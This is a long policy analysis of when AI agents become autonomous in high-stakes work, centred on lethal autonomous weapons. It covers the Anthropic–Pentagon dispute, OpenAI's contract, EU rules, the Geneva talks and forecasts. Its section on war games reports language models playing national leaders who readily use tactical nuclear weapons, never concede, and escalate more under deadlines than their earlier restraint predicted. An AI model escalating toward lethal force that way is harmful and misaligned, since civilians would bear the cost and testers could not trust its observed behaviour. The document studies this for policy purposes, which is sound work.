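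Armies do have error requirements where mistakes would have consequences for them. After the Patriots killed friendly airmen, the inquiry called for more human control. Britain's autonomous Brimstone missile was meant for columns of tanks, where a similar-looking vehicle would probably be another tank. In 2007 Britain hurriedly redesigned it for Afghanistan, fearing that it might mistake a school bus for a truck full of insurgents. The new version let a person mark the target with a laser.

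### What US policy allows

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, does not ban fully autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment before launch, when they choose the weapon, area and time.

The directive also exempts some weapons from its extra review by senior officials, including supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. In effect, the Pentagon's rules depend on what a weapon targets and where it is used, and they are least strict for weapons like Phalanx.

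Outsiders can't easily see how officials apply the review to newer weapons. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment. In June 2026 the president allowed 90 days for a new version of the directive. Small Wars Journal still treated the 2023 text as the rule in force in mid-August, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement since, although the deadline passed in September.

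Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising to use far more robots. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should be able to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

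The command's plan is more modest than its name suggests. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and to adapt them faster. A remotely piloted drone would fit that mission as well as one that picks its own targets, so the October 2027 date is not a date for fully autonomous weapons.

Commanders still say that people decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, says humans "always make final decisions on what to shoot" (TechSpot, *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030*, 2026). That may well be accurate for how his staff use AI to sift data, but it can't be literally true of a Phalanx in automatic mode. A later commander could also change the practice without breaking the directive.

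Congress may set firmer limits. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). ARI wants a law that gives a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exemptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Extra seconds would help only if the person had an independent way to check the target. The crew that shot down the Tornado made a decision, but had little information beyond what the Patriot gave them.

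### Narrow weapons and independent agents

Lethal autonomy does not always come last. Phalanx and Harpy were in service decades before any shop could have let an AI agent handle refunds. Two premises of the argument for a delay do not hold for these weapons. Their tasks were narrow enough not to require general improvements in AI, and militaries used them without first showing that they met a strict limit on harmful errors.

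But these weapons have limited autonomy, and people do much of the difficult thinking beforehand. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic has to know whether friendly aircraft are near. Whoever launches a Harpy judges that the radars in its search area belong to the enemy. Even for the drone in Zaporizhzhia, people apparently chose the destination and the type of target.

An independent lethal agent would receive only a goal, such as stopping the enemy from crossing a river. It would have to plan a route, find and identify targets, and choose how to strike them. *Defining Autonomy*, the CSIS study, reports that no one has fielded a weapon that does all this on board, though Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Agents that do lower-consequence work, such as writing software, already receive a goal and choose their own steps toward it.

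Lethal agents with that much independence therefore still lag behind non-lethal ones. The trials in Ukraine suggest that this gap will probably close before anyone demonstrates 99.999% or 99.9999% reliability. An army that is losing pilots and radio links may field such a weapon as soon as it hits more often than the alternative, whatever its rate of harmful errors.

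## Can general-purpose AI models be trusted with lethal decisions?

Most weapons that already choose their own targets run software built for a single job. A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT could take over far more of the decision to attack. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude that way, because it considered today's models too unreliable. Published tests give that judgment some support, though few involve real targeting and most used models that have since been superseded.

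### Recognising a target and choosing one

According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), software already finds, tracks and identifies possible targets in an attack, ranks them, times the shot and steers the weapon. A narrow program does one or more of these jobs with a limited range of inputs.

Suppose a commander orders an attack on ammunition trucks that cross a certain bridge at night. A narrow program identifies trucks in video of the bridge. Its makers know roughly what kinds of images it will receive, so they can measure how often it is wrong. A general-purpose model could read the order, compare the video with an informant's report and some intercepted calls, and conclude that the third truck is carrying the ammunition. It could recognise the truck correctly and still choose the wrong target, because the informant lied or because the order exempted vehicles carrying wounded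 people. Nobody can list every order and report such a model might receive, so any test covers only a small sample.

A model can also influence lethal decisions without firing a weapon itself. According to Fox News, the US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict and says that humans make the final decisions. But if a model ranks 200 targets overnight and an officer has one minute to review each, the officer's approval may become the rubber-stamping that ARI warns about.

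### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those two.

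In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, dated 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and accepted that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense" (Amodei, 2026). But he said today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that such weapons, without proper oversight, cannot match the judgment of trained troops, and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

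Amodei was therefore arguing about timing, and left open that Claude's successors might one day run such weapons. His definition of fully autonomous weapons, those that take humans out of the loop entirely, was also narrower than the Pentagon's. He opposed mass surveillance for a different reason, calling it incompatible with democratic values.

Anthropic's judgment that its own product is unfit for a paying customer's purpose is more believable than praise would be, although the company also benefits from a reputation for caution. Amodei told the Pentagon by email that the company based its view on how its models behave, including in unusual cases, and how they fail. His public statement gives no test results, so outsiders cannot check the company's view.

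Anthropic's limits were promises in a contract. The company could not have enforced them by technical means, because the military's version of Claude ran on systems where Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down.

### The Pentagon's reply

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". The next month he demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". President Trump likewise said that the choice of how to fight belongs to the commander-in-chief.

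This argument is about who decides, and it does not depend on Claude being reliable. An army can insist on its right to use a weapon and then leave it in storage because it misses too often. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Nolan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that the Pentagon also denied intending to remove humans from targeting decisions. If that denial was true, Anthropic's limit on weapons would have had little effect on the Pentagon at the time.

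Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The Pentagon's practical worry was that there would be no time to call with a missile seconds from a ship. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, still thought the court had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful uses.

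Amodei had already agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The remaining dispute was whether a supplier may refuse to sell its product for a job it thinks the product will do badly.

### What other companies accepted

Nolan reports that OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to contracts that allow use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI still says it has three red lines, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* lists directing autonomous weapons as one of them.

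The contract is looser than the red line. In the text OpenAI published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". US policy does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, so this clause may exclude very little. The contract also cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and OpenAI believes the contract locks in the current rules. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from Supreme Court precedent that the contract probably doesn't. If that is right, loosening the directive would also loosen the contract.

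OpenAI's technical limits may matter more. The company runs its models only in the cloud, behind safety filters it operates and updates, and not on devices such as drones. A drone that has lost its radio link therefore cannot use them. A military headquarters could still use a cloud model to choose targets for people or other machines to attack. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but it gives OpenAI a view of how the military uses its models, which Anthropic never had.

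More than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for limits like Anthropic's on military use of Google's Gemini models. More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

### The blacklisting and the courts

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He made the declaration under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

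On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request.

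Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes two judges explaining why the Pentagon might distrust Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas said the company's model "is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But the government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so the same worry applies to its replacements. Katsas later wrote that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. This kind of unreliability matters too, because a model that fails to fire at an incoming missile can cause as many deaths as one that fires at the wrong ship.

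Michael told reporters that by early September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other models, including all the work on Maven, a military data and targeting system run by the software company Palantir. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports him saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Speed and popularity don't measure how often a model picks the wrong target. The switch also ended any safety record Claude had built up on this work.

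### Lessons from driverless cars

Armies rarely publish their software's failures, but companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to the regulator. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings (2026) uses those reports to work out how AI weapons might fail. Cummings is an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot. She sorts California's driverless-car crashes in 2023 into four groups. The last column here adds an imagined equivalent for a weapon.

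| What went wrong | Share of crashes | A similar failure in a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| The car probably braked for an obstacle that wasn't there | 50% | It attacks a shadow that it takes for a vehicle |
| Someone did something the car had not expected | 33% | It keeps attacking as soldiers surrender |
| The car missed a real object | 10% | It overlooks a child beside the target |
| The car saw correctly but planned badly | 7% | It flies into a building on the way |

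According to Cummings, the developers had foreseen only the two smaller groups. The other 83% of crashes were of kinds that emerged once the cars drove on real streets. She concludes that armies that test AI weapons only in simulation may never find the weapons' most common faults, and she wants governments to build physical test ranges.

That conclusion is well supported, but her figures do not show that the cars are dangerous, because they are shares of crashes and leave out how often the cars crash. Cummings is concerned that other vehicles rear-ended the driverless car in half of its crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers. But if human drivers had 100 crashes over some distance and driverless cars had 40, the humans would be rear-ended 30 times and the driverless cars only 20. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

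She also says that no company operates an actual self-driving car, because remote workers help them all. For cars, this is partly a dispute about what "self-driving" means. The need for remote help matters more for weapons, which move too fast for a remote worker to help and may have no communication link to one.

Her evidence against general-purpose models is weaker, because it includes studies of GPT-4's route planning and a 53% score on spatial reasoning from a 2023 paper, and today's models are much more capable. Her claim that such models cannot reliably do mathematics is out of date. Her concern that they cannot reliably check whether they have done a task correctly is better supported, since most of the models in the Princeton tests could not identify their own mistakes on airline desk tasks.

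Driving is also easier than war in one respect, because other drivers don't try to fool the car. ARI warns that enemies will feed false data to AI weapons and learn to exploit patterns in the weapons' behavior.

### Language models in nuclear war games

Several researchers have put general-purpose models in charge of imaginary countries. In the most detailed of these experiments, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

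Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate an accident, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
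|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are smaller ones meant for the battlefield. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice, though one of those choices was already an expanded nuclear campaign. Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, and no model ever chose one, even when losing.

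For anyone who has to certify a model, the effect of deadlines is more troubling than the totals. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. A tester who had seen only the games without a limit would have thought it the most restrained of the three models. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. Either way, the model's restraint in one kind of crisis poorly predicted its behavior in another.

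These games leave out most of what restrains real leaders. Nobody could die, and no generals, allies or voters could object. The instructions gave the leaders personalities, including one with a high tolerance for risk, and each game had a winner, so a model may have played aggressively to win. No people played under the same rules, so we don't know how many would have used the bomb. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games were in English and asks whether other languages could make models more restrained. If they do, translating an order could change whether a model attacks.

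Earlier experiments were simpler but found similar behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which five models each ran eight countries through a 14-day crisis, with 27 possible actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted it. A 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario strongly affected their answers.

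The war games are better evidence against letting a model decide when to escalate than against letting it identify targets. Running a country in a crisis is a different job from deciding whether a truck is carrying ammunition, and a model might do the first badly and the second well.

### Tests of target recognition

The few military results that have become public involve narrow image-recognition programs. In 2021 Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described an experimental program that had been trained to find a single missile in images taken at a slant. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%.

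Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Both programs are old, and newer ones are probably better. But in each case a change of viewpoint or weather caused most of the loss in accuracy, and an army can't choose to fight only in conditions like those in the software's training images. A general-purpose model that relied on such a program would also be misled by its mistakes.

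### Compared with a tired soldier

Soldiers also make lethal mistakes, sometimes because they haven't slept for two nights or think someone is about to fire at them. A model doesn't get tired or fear for its life. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter from a US government commission on AI, calls misidentification the leading cause of unintended attacks in combat, and argues that better AI recognition could save civilians.

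This is a serious argument, but the human error rate is unclear. In an earlier article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings noted that engineers often don't know whether a person or a machine would do a job better.

A fair comparison would give soldiers and the model the same scenes, the same orders and the same time to decide. It would include cases where holding fire was correct, which battlefield records seldom count. It would also have to count missed targets separately from mistaken attacks. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass, including 50 tanks. Soldiers who recognise 84% of tanks, and mistake one other vehicle in 100 for a tank, would hit 42 tanks and nine or ten other vehicles. A program that recognises only 60% of tanks, but mistakes one other vehicle in 1,000, would hit 30 tanks and about one other vehicle. The army might prefer the soldiers, but the program would be safer for people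 in the other vehicles. The 84% and 60% figures alone don't show which is safer.

Someone also has to find out what each attack hit. If soldiers choose the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks, a model needs about 3,000 attacks without a mistake to show that it is no worse. If nobody learns what 100 of those attacks hit, all 100 could have been mistakes, and the model's error rate could be as high as one in 30.

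An autonomous model should be compared with a soldier who has the model's help, since armies already use AI that way. A model that makes fewer mistakes than an unaided soldier may still make more than a soldier who uses it and has time to check its work.

The Pentagon has a way to collect some of this evidence. Before it approved each new Claude model, it tested the model on prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with people's, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If the Pentagon published scores for targeting tasks, outsiders could check Amodei's claim against them.

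They would also need to know what score would be good enough, and neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon appears to have named an acceptable error rate. Amodei's phrase "not reliable enough" sets no threshold. Neither does "any lawful use", because the law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians and requires precautions but sets no numerical limit on honest mistakes. If the two sides agreed on a limit of, say, one wrong attack in 10,000 decisions, the Pentagon could test a model on 30,000 recorded cases whose right answers it already knew. A model that failed would not be ready, but even if it passed, the Pentagon would still need evidence that the model could do as well in a new war, against an enemy trying to deceive it.

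## Is the error requirement really what causes the delay?

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has named an error rate at which a model could choose targets, so something other than an error requirement must be keeping people in that job. Some civilian decisions about autonomy don't depend on a required error rate either. Utah let a program renew prescriptions on loose evidence of its accuracy, and American airliners must carry two pilots regardless of the autopilot's record.

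If the error requirement causes the delay, each job should open to autonomous agents soon after they are shown to meet its error limit. Unsettled liability, slow institutions or refusal to use agents on moral grounds could keep a job closed longer, while competition could open it sooner.

### Who pays when no person decided

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused his claim. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in 2024 ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. A company can accept liability for its agents' mistakes when they handle fares and refunds.

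Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 settles who pays when a driverless car crashes. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then seek to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. Yet Britain had no public driverless ride service in 2020, when Waymo opened one in Phoenix under ordinary American accident law, so clear liability was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for launching such a service.

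Liability still affects the date because it changes the price of an error. Suppose an insurer covers the dosing agent and charges for the worst error rate consistent with the agent's record. After 30,000 doses without a death, that rate is one in 10,000. At $5 million per death, the premium is $500 a dose, a hundred times the cost of a pharmacist's check. The premium falls to $5 only after three million doses without a death. An insurer that assumed a lower error rate would charge less, but it would have little history to support that assumption.

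Jury awards over a death can also far exceed $5 million. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed one person and badly injured another while the car's Autopilot was on. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. A hospital that feared a verdict of that size would need an error rate of about one in 49 million before it dropped a $5 check. That is 1.7 nines beyond one in a million, which would take another two to three and a half years at the recent pace.

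So liability causes delay largely because agents make errors, and a thousandfold fall in errors would eventually make insurance cheap. If liability also has a separate effect, an agent with the same error rate will start work earlier where damages are capped or where its maker agrees to pay them. The company behind the IDx-DR eye test accepted responsibility for its diagnoses and bought malpractice insurance, which removed one reason for a clinic to refuse the test.

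### Europe's high-risk rules

The EU AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems that remain even as accuracy improves. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) lists risk management, data governance and human oversight among them. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that fit each system's risks and degree of autonomy. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, but a dosing agent whose log a pharmacist reads only once a week would probably not comply, even if it never made a mistake.

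These duties cannot explain much of the delay so far, because they do not apply yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the dates are now:

| Type of high-risk AI | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists itself, such as critical infrastructure and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
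| AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A dosing agent would normally count as a medical device, so the later date would apply to it. Until then, Europe's older medical-device rules are the main legal barrier.

One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from Europe's standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Without the standards, even the maker of an excellent agent has to show separately how it meets each requirement. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the amendments mostly cosmetic, a way for the EU to gain time.

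The Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the official reason, which is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in armed conflict. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists robot-assisted surgery and exam scoring as high-risk uses. The Act will therefore impose requirements on exam-grading software that it will not impose on military software that picks bombing targets. If law causes the delay, European armies should use fully autonomous AI before European hospitals do, whereas the error explanation predicts the reverse.

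### Institutions that change slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability tests, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They treat invention, product development and adoption as separate stages, and they expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners had electric motors from the 1880s but saw large productivity gains only about 40 years later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained workers.

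Their evidence from AI itself comes from about 50 programs that organisations use to make decisions about individuals, such as who gets bail or which child may be at risk of abuse. Nearly all of these programs rely on statistical methods that are decades old, and few use modern neural networks, even though such networks have been available for years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a sepsis alarm that the medical-records company Epic sold to American hospitals. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it at a Michigan hospital system, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised so many false alarms that staff had reason to ignore it. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the alarm partly depended on doctors having spotted the infection first.

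But that example supports the error explanation at least as well. Hospitals were right to distrust the alarm because it was wrong too often, and Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason for slow adoption. The two explanations differ only where institutions stay slow after an agent has proved itself. The eye test is better evidence of that, because it met its accuracy targets, yet American clinics still made little use of such tests five years after its approval.

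The best reply is that institutions can move faster when they need to. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, paid for about 840,000 remote medical visits in 2019. In 2020, after the pandemic made waiting rooms dangerous and the government relaxed its payment rules, Medicare paid for 52.7 million. Most of the technology had existed for years, and the delay ended within weeks once it became dangerous. However, regulators were changing where care happened, and human doctors still provided it and remained responsible for it.

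Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who forecast much faster change, also argue in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that individual workers take up AI without waiting for their institutions. Surveys by the American Medical Association support this, since the share of doctors using some form of AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Much of that use is for notes, summaries and other paperwork that the doctor still signs. This growth is strong evidence against slow adoption but weak evidence for early autonomy, because a doctor can start using a chatbot independently but cannot decide alone that its work needs no checking.

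If slow institutions cause the delay, a better model should change little in its first year, and a new business should adopt full autonomy before an old one whose work is equally dangerous. Waymo fits the second prediction, since it had no drivers to retrain and no timetable to rewrite.

### Refusing on principle

Some people object to machines that kill even if they make no mistakes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a May 2025 message, published as the United Nations' *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*, that nobody may delegate life-or-death decisions to machines, and he called for a binding treaty by 2026. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, gave a philosophical reason in 2013, arguing that machines have neither morality nor mortality and that a human being should have to take on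 the burden of each death.

Suppose that soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and a machine would kill one. Someone who judges by results has to prefer the machine, and would add that a dead civilian is no better off because a person made the decision. Heyns's view implies that using the machine may still be wrong, even if nine more civilians would die when soldiers are used instead. An accuracy test can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ on whether the wrong lies only in the deaths or also in how someone decided on them.

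In public debate, people usually combine the principle with claims about reliability. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that a machine "must never have the power to decide" who survives, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). He also wanted to ban weapons with effects that users cannot predict and control, and said that machines cannot assess context as people can. Improving the machines could resolve the last two objections but not the first.

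If moral refusal causes the delay, we would expect people to accept weapons that attack missiles and radars but reject weapons that pick out people, even at the same error rate. Most autonomous weapons in service do attack objects, and Türk wants to prohibit those that target people. But the error explanation also fits, because a missile is much easier to recognise than a soldier who is trying to surrender.

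### The Geneva conference of November 2026

If refusal on principle were delaying these weapons, the law should reflect it. The main forum for negotiating such law is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports a large majority in favour of a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as supporting binding rules or open to negotiating them.

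The convention decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from a treaty supporter's standpoint, describes how the draft text changed on the final night of talks. At the start of the week, a majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate"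 had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons international law forbids and which it regulates, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. States could ratify a treaty only after 2028, so this process will probably not stop any army from fielding a weapon before the end of the decade. Willing states could write a treaty faster elsewhere, but the countries that build most of the weapons could stay out of it.

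A second, less formal restraint came out of talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the same month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported, but no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had put a narrower commitment on record, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

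"Involved" could mean very little. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic is involved in what it shoots, and so is an officer who marks the area on a map where a drone may find and attack targets. If the two countries meant that a person must approve each target, the understanding would rule out weapons the US already has at sea.

### Competition

Competition tends to shorten all these delays. Suppose a company could release its dosing agent today with one fatal error in 100,000 doses, or wait a year and cut that to one in a million. At a million doses a year, waiting would prevent nine deaths in the first year of use. If courts made the company pay $500,000 per death, waiting would save it $4.5 million. If it would lose $20 million of business to a rival in the meantime, it would do better to release now. If it had to pay the full $5 million per death, waiting would save it $45 million,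 so it would wait, even though the agent would be no more dangerous than in the first case.

Something like this has happened in commercial aviation, which has the strictest error requirement. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus began winning orders for a more efficient version of its A320. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that the pressure to compete had led Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule. In two crashes that killed 346 people, software that relied on a single sensor pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA has a rule against designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, but it did not prevent this one because Boeing had classified the fault as less serious.

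Competition makes people more willing to believe that they have met the error requirement, even though the formal requirement stays the same. High-stakes agents should therefore arrive first where a rival is close and the people at risk cannot sue, vote or take their business elsewhere. War fits that description much better than medicine does. The same pressure explains much of the difficulty in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, since a country that expects its enemies to build these weapons gains little from promising not to.

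Competition can also make companies careful. Cruise was competing with Waymo in San Francisco when it lost its permits, and then its parent company's support, after one terrible crash. Competition has this effect only if regulators and the press find out what happened and customers can switch to another company.

### If errors fell a thousandfold tomorrow

One way to separate these explanations is to imagine that every agent's rate of harmful errors falls a thousandfold overnight and nothing else changes. Jobs that were closed to agents because of errors should then open quickly. The answers here are judgments based on the rules and records of late 2026.

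| Use | Fully autonomous within a year? | What would still hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds, bookings and routine office work | Yes, where it isn't already | Habit |
| Changing live software | Yes, at most companies | Security rules in banks and similar firms |
| Renewing routine prescriptions | In more American states | Laws that require a prescriber |
| Setting hospital drug doses | In a few trial hospitals | Licensing, pharmacists' duties, liability |
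| Driverless taxis | In more cities | Building cars, obtaining permits |
| Airliners without pilots | No | The two-pilot rule, proof, a fallback in flight |
| Drones that pick targets at the front | Yes, in armies already at war | Little |
| General-purpose models that choose human targets | Possibly, in some armies | Moral objections, suppliers' terms, fear of deception |

Live software is the clearest case for the error explanation. Programmers already have the tools, few laws restrict their use, and people still review the work mainly because agents break things. Drug dosing is a mixed case. If the agent's wrong doses fell from one in 100 to one in 100,000, and one in a hundred of those were fatal, it would kill one patient in ten million. Hospitals that pooled their records could soon confirm that it met the one-in-a-million limit. The FDA aims to decide on new kinds of medical device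 within 150 days of review, so the agent could conceivably get a licence within a year. But American hospitals generally need a pharmacist to review a drug order before the first dose, and someone would have to change that rule to let an agent work alone.

If AI became more accurate, airliners would still have pilots, partly because testing could not prove that a pilotless one met the FAA's limit. Front-line drones are already spreading with error rates that no hospital would accept. Jamming and the loss of pilots started that change, and better accuracy would only speed it up. If the improvement could be demonstrated, it would answer Amodei's objection that models are too unreliable to choose human targets, but it would give Guterres no reason to change his mind.

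## What dates have forecasters given?

Most dated forecasts about AI agents concern programming, research or general ability, and they cluster between 2027 and 2030. Forecasts about dangerous work are much rarer. The clearest comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. Metaculus (2025) asked when a member of the G-20, a group of major economies, would field lethal AI weapons that need no human in the loop. In August 2025 the median answer was May 2031, but only 17 people had responded.

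Asking the same people about both kinds of work gives a better estimate of the lag. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues did this in a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018).

The last column of the table shows which of four dates each forecast comes closest to: first demonstration, first real use, licensed routine use or wide use.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or chance | Closest milestone |
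|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower-consequence work** | | | |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2016 | Machines do retail sales better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2031 | First demonstration |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents can do the work of an employee or intern | About 2035 | Routine use |
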